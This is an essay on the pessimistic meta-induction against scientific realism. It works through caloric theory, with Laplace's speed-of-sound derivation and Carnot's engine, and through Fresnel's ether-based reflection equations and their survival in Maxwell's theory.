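# The Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Completeness of Physics

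## The argument from abandoned theories

The pessimistic meta-induction is an argument from the history of science about how much of current science we should believe. Scientists have often held theories that explained a great deal and predicted well, and later decided that the things at the centre of those theories do not exist. Examples include caloric, the fluid that many eighteenth-century chemists identified with heat, and the ether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled. Present theories also explain and predict well, so, the argument goes, scientists will probably decide that the things at their centre do not exist either. The argument is an induction because it generalises from cases, and it is "meta" because it is about theories that scientists themselves reached by induction.

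The argument is directed against scientific realism, the view that the successful theories of mature sciences are approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. "Approximately true" means close to the truth but not exactly true, and philosophers have no agreed way of measuring how close a theory is. The dispute over realism is about as old as modern physics. Cardinal Bellarmine treated Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy as a useful instrument for describing how the heavens appear, while Galileo held that the planets really do orbit the Sun. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* begins its history with this contrast.

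### The no-miracles argument

The no-miracles argument holds that scientific theories are probably approximately true, because their success would otherwise be inexplicable. Nobody has seen an electron, for example, but trails of droplets appear in cloud chambers (vessels of vapour that make the paths of charged particles visible), and the needles of galvanometers swing when a current flows, much as we should expect if there were particles with a certain charge and mass. If there are no such particles, many different kinds of instrument behave by luck as though there were. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called this a "cosmic coincidence" in 1963, in a passage that Timothy Lyons's short book *Scientific Realism* (2025) places near the start of the modern debate. Hilary Putnam's *What Is "Realism"?* (1975) supplied the wording that philosophers now quote: if there are no gravitational fields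 and no curved space-time, it is a miracle that theories about them predict anything.

In 1980 the antirealist Bas van Fraassen offered a rival explanation. Scientists throw out theories that predict badly, so the survivors predict well. Alan Musgrave replied that this explains why scientists have successful theories, but not why any particular theory succeeds. Nor does it explain novel prediction, the correct prediction of a fact that nobody used in building the theory (a stricter definition also requires that the fact was unknown at the time). If a theory survived because it fitted the known facts, there is no obvious reason for it to fit further ones. The no-miracles argument is strongest when applied to novel predictions, and most realists since Musgrave have based their case on them.

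The argument still needs a link from approximate truth to success, and that link is weaker than it looks. Lyons imagines a theory identical to present physics except that the electron's charge is greater by somewhere between a billionth and a thousandth, while the proton's is unchanged. By any ordinary measure this is nearly the same theory, but under it atoms would not be neutral, matter would repel matter, and the predictions would fail catastrophically. A realist can answer that a proper measure of closeness would count this error as large. But if the only reason to count it as large is that the predictions fail, the realist is assuming the link in dispute.

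### From the bankruptcy of science to Laudan's list

Doubts of this kind reached the French reading public before they reached philosophy journals. Stathis Psillos's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts the dispute. In 1889 the critic Ferdinand Brunetière asked whether natural selection might soon be forgotten like Descartes's vortices, the whirlpools of fine matter that he thought carried the planets round. Tolstoy argued in 1893 that later generations would regard some of the science of his day as his own age regarded scholasticism, since nobody had a right to suppose that the nineteenth century was an exception. In 1895 Brunetière, back from a visit to the Vatican, declared science at least partly bankrupt, a charge that gave the dispute its name.

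The physiologist Charles Richet answered with an induction of his own. In 1823 two researchers had said it was almost certain that nobody would ever find the colouring matter of blood, but forty years later chemists had isolated and analysed haemoglobin. Richet and the chemist Marcelin Berthelot also made a large concession, that science had never promised to reveal the inner nature of things, only to establish facts and laws. That answers the charge of bankruptcy by giving up most of what a realist wants to keep. Henri Poincaré and Ludwig Boltzmann looked instead for something that survives a change of theory, Poincaré in the equations and Boltzmann more widely. Brunetière's chosen example has turned out to be a poor one, because natural selection is still at the centre of biology.

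The argument returned in the 1970s, when some philosophers had begun to defend realism as an empirical hypothesis that the history of science could test. Putnam, one of these philosophers, stated the argument in order to block it. Suppose that the theoretical entities of each generation turn out, according to later science, not to exist. Then an induction becomes overwhelming: no theoretical term of more than fifty years ago referred, so no theoretical term now in use refers. A term refers if it names a real thing. "Phlogiston", the name for a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off, does not refer. Putnam called this meta-induction "disastrous" and repeated it in his 1978 book *Meaning and the Moral Sciences*. He offered its premise only as a supposition, to show what would follow if scientific knowledge failed to converge.

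Mary Hesse (1977), in *Truth and the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, did assert something close to it. Her principle of no privilege holds that present theories are as liable to radical conceptual change as past ones. She argues that successive theories give conflicting answers about what the world is made of, so they cannot all be true, and since none has a privilege over the others, all are false. The conflict alone would show only that at most one of them is true. The conclusion that all are false also requires the principle, which Hesse drew from an induction over the history of science. Psillos objects that the conflict itself needs proof, since an old theory and a new one may be describing the same things in different ways.

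William Newton-Smith estimated in 1981 that scientists will discover any theory to be false within, "say", 200 years. The figure is plainly a guess. Newton's theory of gravity, published in 1687, had lasted 228 years when Einstein replaced it in 1915. Newton-Smith's conclusion was also much milder than Hesse's. He held that current theories are strictly false but that later theories may still be nearer to the truth than earlier ones, and he remained a realist on that ground.

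The most cited text, Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), lists twelve theories that were once successful but whose central terms, as scientists now believe, referred to nothing. Seven come from physics and astronomy: the crystalline spheres of the heavens, circular inertia, the effluvia that once explained static electricity, caloric, the vibratory theory of heat, and the optical and electromagnetic ethers. The other five are phlogiston in chemistry, catastrophism and its universal flood in geology, the humours of medicine, the vital forces of physiology, and spontaneous generation. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia adds a thirteenth, the gravitational ether of Fatio and Le Sage. Laudan mentions Le Sage's ether some pages earlier in his paper but leaves it off the list.

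The theories on Laudan's list vary greatly in how strongly they support his argument. Laudan counted a theory as successful if it had worked well, meaning that it explained things in a variety of contexts, led to confirmed predictions and had broad scope. He avoided a much stricter standard because it might leave little success for realists to explain. But nobody thinks humoral medicine would have needed a miracle to do as well as it did. Musgrave complained that few of the listed theories, arguably none, had any novel predictive success. "None" is too strong, because Laudan's own paper cites Fresnel's prediction, from a wave theory of light in the ether, of a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow, which experiment then confirmed. Requiring novel predictive success would therefore shorten the list but leave at least the ether theory on it.

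Laudan added that for every highly successful past theory whose terms referred, one could find half a dozen whose terms did not. He introduced this six-to-one ratio with "I daresay" and had no count to support it, but philosophers have repeated it as a finding. A list made up only of failures cannot yield a ratio, and a real count would need a rule for telling one theory from the next, for example to decide whether the ether counts as one theory or several.

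### Induction, reductio and counterexample

Norton (2026) points out in *Inductive Skepticism in Scientific Antirealism* that Laudan's 1981 paper never uses the word "pessimistic" and never describes its argument as an induction over history. The usual name combines Newton-Smith's "pessimistic induction" with Putnam's "meta-induction". Laudan did endorse the induction in works from 1977 and 1983, according to Lyons (2015), in a handbook chapter also titled *Scientific Realism*. What he was arguing in the 1981 paper is open to dispute, and readers have drawn three different arguments from the same history.

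As an induction it goes like this, where a posit is an entity, property or process whose existence is part of the theory:

1. Many past theories were successful.
2. Most of those theories had central posits that, by present lights, do not exist.
3. Present theories do not differ from past ones in any way that would protect them.
4. So the central posits of present theories probably do not exist either, and scientists will probably abandon them.

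The claim that many past theories succeeded is well supported on Laudan's loose standard of success, but less so if only novel predictions count. The claim that most of those theories failed to refer requires a count that nobody has supplied, and it also depends on how generously one interprets old terms. Realists most strongly dispute the claim that nothing protects present theories from the same failure, because they think better evidence protects them. Norton observes that astronomers should not doubt that the planets orbit the Sun just because Ptolemy put the Earth in the middle. Critics also question whether the past cases are a fair sample and whether the inference neglects base rates.

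Norton also objects that the argument undermines itself. If we cannot trust induction in the best sciences, we should not trust this much weaker induction about them. An antirealist can reasonably reply that we may accept ordinary generalisation from observed cases, including the publicly recorded fates of past theories, while doubting the particular step from a theory's success to the reality of its unobservable posits.

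The induction is still odd, because it relies on present physics to establish that there is no ether, yet its conclusion is that present physics is probably false. Psillos's reconstruction builds on this reliance by treating the argument as a reductio that starts from the realist's own premise. The realist assumes that current successful theories are close to the truth. If they are, past theories were not, because their posits and mechanisms have no place in the current account. Yet those past theories were successful. Success therefore does not go with closeness to the truth, and the realist has lost the reason for the opening assumption. This does not establish that current theories are false or that anyone will abandon them, only that their success is no reason to think them true.

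Psillos set the argument out in this way partly to show that a realist can challenge the claim that past theories were not close to the truth. If the parts of an old theory that produced its predictions survive in the new one, and the only parts dropped are ones the predictions did not depend on, then the old theory was close to the truth in the parts that survived. Selective realism is the position that we should believe only the parts of a theory that produced its successes. Whether it answers the argument depends on the details of how particular predictions were derived.

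Lyons argues by counterexample rather than by projection or reductio. The realist holds that successful theories are approximately true. Lyons replies that some successful theories cannot be even approximately true, which refutes the realist's claim just as a black swan refutes "all swans are white". It does not follow which current theories are false, and objections to the sample do not apply because the argument does not generalize from a sample. Lyons also meets Musgrave's challenge by offering cases of novel success, including caloric, phlogiston, Fresnel's ether and Bohr's atom of 1913.

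Psillos protests that on this reading history plays no role, since a single counterexample from any date would do. Lyons answers that more cases make the premise more secure, and that each adds another success that realism cannot explain. A more damaging reply is that few realists need a claim without exceptions. Kiwis do not refute the generalization that birds fly. Lyons regards the retreat to "successful theories are usually approximately true" as ruinous, because it allows that some successes are miracles and so gives up the argument that justified realism. That seems too quick, since someone can hold that success makes truth likely without holding that it makes truth certain. But "usually" is a claim about frequency, so the realist who adopts it must again ask how often successful theories have been badly wrong, which is the question the induction was meant to answer.

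### False, false in places, or incomplete

People who say current physics will turn out to be wrong may mean any of three things. They may mean that it is radically false, so that its central posits, such as electrons, will turn out not to exist, as phlogiston did. They may mean that it is strictly false somewhere, because a law holds only approximately or a description needs correcting. Or they may mean that it is incomplete and leaves out something that exists or happens.

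An example adapted from Putnam distinguishes incompleteness, falsehood and radical error. Suppose an account of Venus gives the planet's mass, diameter and orbit correctly, to within stated margins, but says nothing about its atmosphere. Venus has a great deal of carbon dioxide, so the account is incomplete, but every sentence in it is true. If we add that the atmosphere is mostly nitrogen, the account becomes false, but "Venus" still names the same planet and most of the rest remains correct. The error would be radical only if there were no such planet. If we instead add to the original account the sentence "and Venus has no other features", the account becomes false because it is incomplete. Whether a physical theory is merely incomplete or false can therefore depend on whether anyone has claimed that it covers everything.

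Some theories in physics have been wrong about things they successfully referred to. Nothing exactly fits the description of the electron in Bohr's early theory, but there are particles with the charge and mass that Bohr gave it, and their flow is the current in a wire. Putnam concludes that Bohr was referring to these particles and had some of their properties wrong. He invokes a "principle of benefit of the doubt", which nobody would extend to phlogiston. Laudan accepts that a theory can refer and still be badly mistaken. His examples include the chemical theories of the 1920s that referred to real atomic nuclei but wrongly took them to have no internal structure.

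The arguments differ in which of these conclusions they support. Hesse's argument and Putnam's version of the meta-induction would show that current theories are radically false. Newton-Smith's supports only the conclusion that they are strictly false, which a realist can accept because "approximately true" already implies it. The history is hardly needed to establish this for present physics, since general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) and quantum field theory (the framework of particle physics) conflict, so at least one of them, as Lyons notes, cannot be strictly true. None of the three forms of the argument implies that physics is incomplete, because a record of abandoned posits is evidence about whether the things in a theory exist, and only indirectly about whether there are further things outside it.

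### Why physics is the hardest test

Realists usually limit their claim to mature sciences, which excludes humours and vital forces but not the ether. Putnam himself remarked that physics counts as mature if any science does, and Laudan used the remark against him, since the optical and electromagnetic ethers belonged to nineteenth-century mathematical physics. Physics also has the most precise successes, so if success is a sign of truth in any science, it should be one in physics. When a theory gets a measured quantity right to several decimal places, and nobody used that quantity to build the theory, luck is a much less plausible explanation than it is when a treatment sometimes helps a patient.

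Physics has also seen the deepest changes in what it says exists. In Newton's theory gravity is a force acting across empty space, and in Einstein's it is the curvature of space-time. Newton's law can still be derived from Einstein's theory as an approximation when gravity is weak and speeds are low, so the two theories predict nearly the same values in those conditions. Putnam sees Einstein's theory as a better account of the same gravitational field. Laudan replies that only selected parts of an old theory can be recovered in this way. Nineteenth-century physicists made claims about the density and compressibility of the ether, and these cannot be limiting cases of a theory in which there is no ether. Both points are correct, but they leave open whether the old theories' predictions depended on the discarded parts. The only way to find out is to go through the derivations.

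## Caloric and the speed of sound

Unlike the humours or the crystalline spheres, caloric helped physicists calculate a value for the speed of sound that is still correct. According to the theory that prevailed around 1800, caloric was a weightless fluid whose particles repelled one another and were attracted to ordinary matter. A body grew hotter when caloric flowed in and colder when it flowed out, and no process could create or destroy it. Antoine Lavoisier named the fluid, and French chemists listed it as an element.

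People had good reasons to believe in caloric. *Ludwig Boltzmann, Transport Equation and the Second Law* explains that heat looked like a substance because the Sun's heat reaches us across empty space. Heat also passes from hot bodies to cold ones, as a fluid spreads from where it is dense to where it is thin. If we mix a litre of water at 20 °C with a litre at 60 °C, we get two litres at about 40 °C, as we should if one litre gains the caloric that the other loses. The theory could also explain why ice at 0 °C stays at that temperature while it melts, even though it takes in enough heat to warm the same amount of water by 80 °C. Calorists, as historians call the theory's supporters, held that the caloric had combined with the ice and become "latent", so that a thermometer no longer registered it.

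Caloric theory explained why bodies expand when heated. Each particle of matter was thought to have an atmosphere of caloric, and neighbouring atmospheres pushed each other apart while gravity pulled the particles together. Added heat strengthened the push, so the particles settled further apart. *History and outlook of statistical physics* describes both this mechanism and the main objection to the theory, which is that friction can produce heat for as long as the rubbing continues, but a body should hold only a limited amount of caloric. The objection changed few calorists' minds. Physicists gave up caloric after the 1840s, when James Joule and others established that heat and mechanical work convert into each other.

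### Laplace's correction

Newton worked out that the speed of sound depends on how stiffly air resists compression and on how dense it is. The square of the speed equals the change in pressure per unit change in density, dP/dρ. Newton assumed that pressure is proportional to density, which is Boyle's law and holds at constant temperature. The speed is then √(P/ρ). For air at 0 °C and normal pressure, P is 101,325 pascals and ρ is 1.293 kilograms per cubic metre, which gives 280 metres per second, while the measured speed is about 331. Newton knew that his formula gave too low a speed, and explained the difference by supposing that sound crosses the solid particles of air instantly and that water vapour in the air plays no part in carrying it.

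Pierre-Simon Laplace found the real cause, which is that sound compresses and expands air hundreds of times a second, too fast for heat to flow in or out. Physicists call such changes "adiabatic". Rapid compression warms the air, which raises its pressure further. If a sound wave raises the density by 1 per cent at 0 °C, the air warms by about 1.1 °C and the pressure rises by 1.4 per cent rather than 1. Air is therefore 1.4 times as stiff as Newton assumed, which increases the speed of sound by a factor of the square root of 1.4, or 1.183, from 280 to 331 metres per second.

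The factor 1.4, written γ, is the heat needed to warm air by one degree at constant pressure divided by the heat needed at constant volume. Laplace had rougher values for it, so the agreement was less close than it is now. Physicists had long known the speed of sound, so his result fails the stricter test for a novel prediction, which requires that the fact was unknown. But γ can be measured without measuring sound, so the formula does not have the speed built into it, even though Laplace was looking for something that would close the gap. In a further check, described in a memoir quoted in *On the velocity of sound in water* (2017), the physicists Jean-Daniel Colladon and Charles Sturm compared the speed they observed in water with the speed given by a formula that allowed for no warming. They took the comparison as proof that compressing water releases very little heat.

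Caloric was used to explain why air warms when compressed. In this theory, air contained latent caloric, and compressing the air released some of it, much as squeezing a sponge releases water. Laplace went on to build a detailed model in 1821, which *Entropy, Nonequilibrium, Chaos and Infinitesimals* describes. In his model, the molecules of a gas stayed essentially in place, each holding a quantity of caloric, and any two repelled each other with a force proportional to the product of their quantities. According to current physics, nearly all of this is wrong.

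### Carnot's engine

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work an engine can get out of heat. His ideal engine is a cylinder of gas that goes through four steps. The gas expands while touching a hot body, taking in heat, and then expands further without gaining or losing heat, which cools it. It then contracts while touching a cold body, giving up heat, and finally contracts without gaining or losing heat until it is back at its original temperature and volume. Carnot compared this to a waterfall driving a mill. In his account, caloric did work as it "fell" from the hot body to the cold one, and all of it reached the cold body.

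Carnot argued that no engine could get more work from the same heat than his. If one did, part of its work could drive Carnot's engine in reverse, which would lift the caloric back up to the hot body. Both bodies would then be as they were at the start, with some work left over, and the two engines together could produce work from nothing forever. Carnot concluded, as physicists still teach, that the most work anyone can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures of the two bodies, not on whether the engine runs on steam or air.

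The proof has a false premise. The cold body returns to its original state only if it receives as much heat as left the hot body, and in a working engine it receives less. Between 100 °C and 0 °C, the best possible engine turns about 27 of every 100 units of heat into work and passes on 73, whereas in Carnot's account all 100 arrive. Carnot had doubts about the theory of heat. *A critique of Sadi Carnot's work* (2013) quotes him as writing that its foundation "does not appear to be of unquestionable solidity". In 1850 Rudolf Clausius reached Carnot's result without assuming that heat is conserved. If one engine's work exactly drives the other, the only effect of the pair is to move heat from the cold body to the hot one. Clausius ruled this out with a new premise, that heat does not pass from cold to hot by itself.

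### Working posits and idle ones

Philip Kitcher and Psillos each developed a selective realism that could accommodate such cases. Kitcher distinguished working posits, the parts of a theory that produce its success, from posits that apparently have to exist if the theory's explanations are true but that do not themselves do the explaining. As Lyons (2009) explains in *Criteria for Attributing Predictive Responsibility in the Scientific Realism Debate*, Psillos requires realists to find the parts of an old theory that were essential to its successes and then show that later theories kept them.

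Psillos applied this to caloric. Laplace's calculation of the speed of sound did not depend on heat being a fluid, and neither did the law that Siméon Denis Poisson derived for how a gas's pressure and density change together when no heat enters or leaves it. Carnot's account of the engine did not require heat to be conserved, as Clausius showed. Psillos added that careful scientists of the time, such as the Scottish chemist Joseph Black, had not committed themselves to the fluid. If this is right, the successes never gave anyone a good reason to believe in caloric, and its abandonment does not count against realism.

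Hasok Chang (2003), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, disputes the history, arguing that the beliefs later physicists rejected, those about the properties of material caloric, were central to the theory's successes. Adiabatic heating is an example. Alai (2021), in *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment*, reports Chang's point that the only explanation available at the time was that compression drives caloric out of its combination with matter. Without caloric, Laplace would have had no explanation for why his correction should apply.

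What the calorists believed is also in dispute. Kyle Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, quotes Lavoisier as saying that one can hardly think about the phenomena of heat without admitting a special fluid, a claim Lavoisier repeated in later work. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that ordinary standards for judging historical accounts are enough to settle who is right about Black and Lavoisier. The quotations favour Stanford, at least on Lavoisier, because someone who finds it hard even to conceive of heat without a fluid is not suspending judgement about the fluid.

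### The charge of hindsight

Stanford's best-known objection, from a 2006 book quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that realists use present physics to decide both which parts of caloric theory were true and which parts were responsible for its success. In both cases they choose the parts that survive in present physics, so the two judgements would have agreed almost whatever the history had been.

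Psillos replied in 2009 that a theory's success is separate from its replacement. Caloric theory gave good predictions before anyone replaced it, and would have continued to do so if no one had. One can therefore first identify the assumptions its predictions rested on, and only then ask whether present physics contains them. This is a good answer as far as method goes, but someone has to do the work in that order. Lyons partly defends Psillos against Stanford, because Psillos's stated test for whether an assumption is essential refers neither to truth nor to later theories. But according to Lyons, Psillos never applied that test to caloric or to the ether.

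Stanford has another argument, which does not depend on the order of work. Realists want to tell us which parts of present theories to believe, so they need a test that scientists can apply while a theory is still in use. Lavoisier was as well placed as anyone to judge what an explanation of heat required, but he judged wrongly. James Clerk Maxwell made the same mistake about the ether. From such cases Stanford draws a new pessimistic induction about our ability to pick out the parts of a theory that its success depends on.

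The argument is a little too quick about Lavoisier, who was saying what could cause the phenomena of heat in general. Deciding which premises a particular calculation uses is easier, and someone can do it well despite being wrong about the cause of heat. But Alai, a realist, concedes much of Stanford's point. Calorists assumed that a gas can warm without receiving heat only if it already contains latent heat, and that only a material substance can lie latent inside another. Given both assumptions, the existence of caloric seemed to follow from adiabatic heating alone. Alai concludes that nobody can ever be certain that an assumption is essential, even in hindsight.

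Alai falls back on the claim that realists do not need this certainty, because a risky prediction that comes true shows that the assumptions behind it contain some truth. Stanford had already answered a similar proposal from the realist Jarrett Leplin. He argued that Aristotle's mechanics and creationist biology also contain some truth, so realists who claim only that much for a theory give no guidance about what to believe.

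### When is a posit essential?

Under Psillos's test, an assumption is essential to a prediction if the other assumptions do not yield the prediction without it and no other available assumption could take its place. A substitute must be consistent with the rest of the theory, potentially explanatory, and not ad hoc, so an assumption made up by writing the prediction into it does not count.

Lyons objected that the requirement about substitutes does not specify when a substitute has to be available: when scientists propose the theory, when they derive the prediction, or at any time in the future. The requirement also excludes too many substitutes, because most respected theories in history either conflicted with the assumptions around the old theory or were ad hoc in Psillos's sense. As a result, almost any assumption will pass as essential. Lyons's deeper objection is that the lack of a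 substitute has no bearing on whether scientists used an assumption to derive their prediction. Lyons wants realists to drop the requirement and give credit to whatever assumptions scientists used. Caloric would then get credit, and since there is no caloric, realism would have a counterexample.

Peter Vickers and Alai repaired the test instead. In their version, a successful derivation gives no reason to believe an assumption that contributes only because it contains a weaker claim that would have been enough. Alai imagines a Newton who held that a demigod sits inside every body and pulls on the others with a force that obeys the inverse-square law. This theory would have predicted everything that Newton's did, but its success would be no evidence for demigods, because the force law it contains is enough to derive the predictions. The weaker claim has to be part of the stronger one, not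 just follow from it. "It is spring" is part of "it is April". "It is April or the streets are wet" also follows from "it is April", but it is not a part because it brings in a new subject.

The repaired test is easier to apply because it doesn't require a search through rival theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists critics who think it still fails. One of them, Dana Tulodziecki, gives as a counterexample the nineteenth-century theory that bad air causes disease. Vickers also noticed that the weakening may continue until only equations are left. The position would then become structural realism, the view that theories give us knowledge of relations but not of the things related.

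### The derivation, line by line

Laplace's formula follows in five steps, where Q stands for heat and T for temperature measured from absolute zero.

1. The square of the speed of sound is dP/dρ.
2. The pressure of a gas is proportional to its density multiplied by its temperature.
3. To change the pressure and density of a small parcel of air by dP and dρ takes an amount of heat dQ = A dP + B dρ, where A and B depend on the condition of the air.
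4. In a sound wave no heat enters or leaves the parcel, so dQ = 0 and dP/dρ = −B/A.
5. Heating the parcel at constant volume raises its pressure in proportion to T, so the heat needed per degree is AP/T. Heating it at constant pressure lowers its density in proportion, so the heat needed per degree is −Bρ/T. Dividing the constant-pressure figure by the constant-volume one gives γ = −Bρ/AP. Hence dP/dρ = γP/ρ, and the speed is √(γP/ρ).

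Lines 1 and 2 are mechanics and a measured gas law, and involve no theory of heat. In line 3 a calorist would take Q to be the total amount of fluid in the parcel and dQ to be the change in it. In present physics there is no such total, because the heat needed to bring air from one condition to another varies with the work done along the way. But the derivation uses only the small amount of heat that a small change requires, so it does not require such a total to exist. An experimenter can measure both quantities of heat in line 5.

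Laplace's sponge would come in at line 4. Psillos, as Alai reports the argument, replaces released caloric with a weaker claim, that compression releases latent heat contained in the air, whatever heat may be. This is still false by current physics, because the extra warmth comes from the work the wave does in compressing the air and was not in the air beforehand. But line 4 needs only the claim that no heat crosses the boundary, so the error about latent heat does not hurt the realist. Caloric fails the repaired test at every line, so Psillos was right that the calculated speed did not depend on it. Chang can still be right that calorists had no other way to make sense of the warming, because explaining why air warms differs from calculating how fast sound travels. Even with two centuries of hindsight, though, Psillos's attempt to state what the derivation needs kept a piece of the old theory.

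Everything left in the five lines is a pressure, a density, a temperature or a measurable amount of heat. An antirealist who believes only what theories say about observable matters could accept almost all of it. So although Laplace's success is not a counterexample to selective realism, it also doesn't show success leading anyone to the truth about something unobservable.

Carnot's proof needs more care, because Clausius's premise about heat and cold bodies can't be obtained just by removing part of Carnot's theory. But Carnot's account does contain a suitable weaker claim, that an engine working in cycles yields work only if heat passes from a hotter body to a colder one. Physicists still accept this claim, and it is enough for the proof because it rules out the two coupled engines, which would produce work with no net heat leaving the hot body. So conserved heat fails the repaired test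 as well, even though Carnot relied on it.

The repair works least well for the expansion of gases. Lyons credits caloric theory with predicting that all gases expand at the same rate when heated, which calorists derived from the mutual repulsion of caloric particles. Alai replaces this repulsion with the claim that heat involves repulsive forces that push the particles of matter apart, and calls the claim true as far as we know. But it is false of gases, whose molecules hardly affect one another between collisions. A hot gas presses harder on its container because its molecules are moving faster. A realist could weaken the claim again, to say only that heat makes every gas push outwards more strongly in the same proportion, but that is practically the fact the calorists were trying to derive. It would be better to ask whether they predicted it at all, since Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac had published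 measurements of it by 1802, well before Laplace's model of 1821. If calorists did predict it from repulsion before anyone had measured it, then a false posit helped produce a successful prediction.

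## The luminiferous ether and Fresnel's equations

The luminiferous, or light-bearing, ether is a harder case for realists than caloric, because the wave theory of light it belonged to predicted things that nobody expected. Physicists believed in the ether because they believed that light was a wave, and every wave they understood was a motion of something, such as air for sound or water for ripples. Sunlight crosses space that contains no air, so something else had to fill it. James Clerk Maxwell later added an argument from energy. Light takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth from the Sun, and he reasoned that something between them must hold its energy during that time.

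The theory's most famous success came from a prize competition that the French Academy of Sciences held in 1818 on diffraction, the bending of light round the edges of things. Augustin Fresnel, a civil engineer, entered a wave theory. Siméon Denis Poisson, a judge who thought that light consisted of particles, deduced from Fresnel's theory that the centre of the shadow of a small round disc should be as bright as if the disc were not there, which seemed absurd. Every point on the disc's edge is equally far from the centre of the shadow, so waves passing the edge arrive there in step and reinforce one another. François Arago, another judge, tried the experiment and saw the spot. Two astronomers had recorded something similar a century earlier, but Fresnel had not used their observation, and Poisson clearly did not expect the spot to appear.

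The bright spot is good evidence that light is a wave but poor evidence for the ether. Poisson's calculation adds up contributions from waves passing round the disc. It depends on light having crests and troughs that can reinforce or cancel, whatever is waving. Fresnel's later work on reflection is a better test, because there he reasoned about the ether's density, velocity and energy.

### Reflection from glass

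By 1821 Fresnel had concluded that light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, like a wave on a rope. The direction of the vibration is the light's polarisation. Liquids and gases do not carry waves of this kind through their interiors, because they do not spring back when one layer slides over another. Solids do spring back, so the ether had to be some sort of solid, although the planets moved through it without slowing down.

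Fresnel then worked out how much light a transparent surface reflects. Light arrives at an angle i and the part that enters bends to an angle r, both measured from the perpendicular to the surface. For light going from air into glass, sin i = n sin r, where n is the refractive index of the glass, about 1.5. The plane of incidence is the plane that contains the incoming and reflected rays. Fresnel's equations give the amplitudes, or sizes, of the reflected and transmitted vibrations as fractions of the incoming amplitude.

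| Direction of vibration | Reflected amplitude | Transmitted amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| At right angles to the plane of incidence | −sin(i − r) / sin(i + r) | 2 sin r cos i / sin(i + r) |
| Within the plane of incidence | tan(i − r) / tan(i + r) | 2 sin r cos i / [sin(i + r) cos(i − r)] |

The minus sign means that reflection reverses the vibration. (The sign in the lower row depends on which direction one counts as positive.)

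When light meets the glass almost head-on, both angles are tiny and i is 1.5 times r. The sines are then proportional to the angles, so the reflected amplitude is −0.5/2.5, or −0.2. Brightness varies as the square of amplitude, so the glass reflects 4 per cent of the light. The transmitted amplitude is 2/2.5, or 0.8. For a given amplitude, light in this glass carries 1.5 times as much energy as light in air, so the transmitted share is 0.8² × 1.5, or the other 96 per cent.

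If the light arrives at 56.3°, r is 33.7° and the two angles add up to 90°. The tangent of 90° is infinite, so the surface reflects none of the light that vibrates in the plane of incidence. It reflects about 15 per cent of the light that vibrates at right angles to that plane. All the reflected light therefore has a single polarisation, and sunglasses that block it remove the glare. David Brewster had discovered in 1815 how this angle depends on the refractive index, but nobody could say why. In 1817 Thomas Young expected the matter to stay unexplained for a long time, but Fresnel explained it four years later.

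Besides accounting for Brewster's angle, which was already known, the equations led Fresnel to a new discovery. Light inside the glass that strikes the surface at more than 41.8° is completely reflected. At these angles the equations yield complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1 and at first sight make no sense as amplitudes. Fresnel guessed that they represented a shift in the timing of the vibration, different for each polarisation. He calculated which reflections inside a piece of glass would make these shifts turn a straight-line vibration into a circular one, and experiment confirmed the result.

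### The same equations without the ether

In *Re-thinking Scientific Realism*, Saatsi (2005) compares Fresnel's derivation with the modern one. For light that vibrates at right angles to the plane of incidence, let the incoming amplitude be 1, the reflected amplitude a and the transmitted amplitude b. Fresnel assumed that the ether was denser in glass than in air, and that its energy was proportional to its density and to the square of the amplitude.

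1. The surface neither creates nor destroys energy, so sin r cos i (1 − a²) = sin i cos r b².
2. The ether on one side of the surface does not slip past the ether on the other side, so 1 + a = b.
3. Dividing line 1 by line 2 gives sin r cos i (1 − a) = sin i cos r b. Replacing b by 1 + a and solving gives a = −sin(i − r)/sin(i + r).

In Maxwell's theory, which dates from the 1860s, a light wave consists of an electric and a magnetic field at right angles to each other and to the ray. Hendrik Lorentz derived Fresnel's equations from this theory in 1875. The part of the electric field along the surface must be the same on both sides, which gives line 2 with an electric field in place of Fresnel's moving ether. The part of the magnetic field along the surface must also match, which gives the first equation in line 3. Multiplying the two conditions produces Fresnel's energy equation. Lorentz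 did not need to assume the conservation of energy, because Maxwell's equations already imply it.

Fresnel's derivation for the other polarisation has a flaw. When light vibrates within the plane of incidence, part of the vibration is perpendicular to the surface. In a solid, this part should also match on both sides, or the ether would come apart at the surface or overlap itself. Fresnel matched only the part along the surface and gave no good reason for ignoring the rest. But the electric field perpendicular to the surface does jump, and is 2.25 times as strong in the air as in glass of index 1.5. When George Green worked out in 1837 how a proper elastic solid would reflect waves, he could not recover Fresnel's tangent formula. So if Fresnel had taken the solid ether more seriously, he would have got one of his two equations wrong.

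Others tried to design an ether that would behave as the equations required. James MacCullagh proposed one whose parts resisted being rotated but not being squeezed. It gave the right results, but no known material behaves this way. George FitzGerald showed in 1878 that MacCullagh's equations were Maxwell's under another interpretation. Maxwell still thought of the fields as states of an ether.

The Earth's motion raised another problem for the ether. If light has a fixed speed through the ether, and the Earth moves through the ether at about 30 kilometres per second, the speed of light measured on Earth should depend on its direction. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this effect in 1887 and found nothing of the expected size. Lorentz kept the ether, but in his theory it had almost no mechanical properties except being at rest. In Einstein's special relativity of 1905, light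 has the same speed for all observers in uniform motion, so nothing identifies any of them as being at rest in the ether. Physicists kept the electromagnetic fields but stopped looking for a medium that the fields were states of.

### Keeping the equations

Poincaré used Fresnel's equations to answer the charge that science was bankrupt. In a lecture to physicists in Paris in 1900, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he described people who saw in the history of science only "ruins accumulated on ruins". He argued that Fresnel's equations had survived because they express real relations. Physicists now called an electric current what they had once called a motion, but he thought both names were just pictures standing in for real objects that nature "will eternally hide from us". He did not doubt that such things exist, but in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) he held that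 science can reach only the relations between them.

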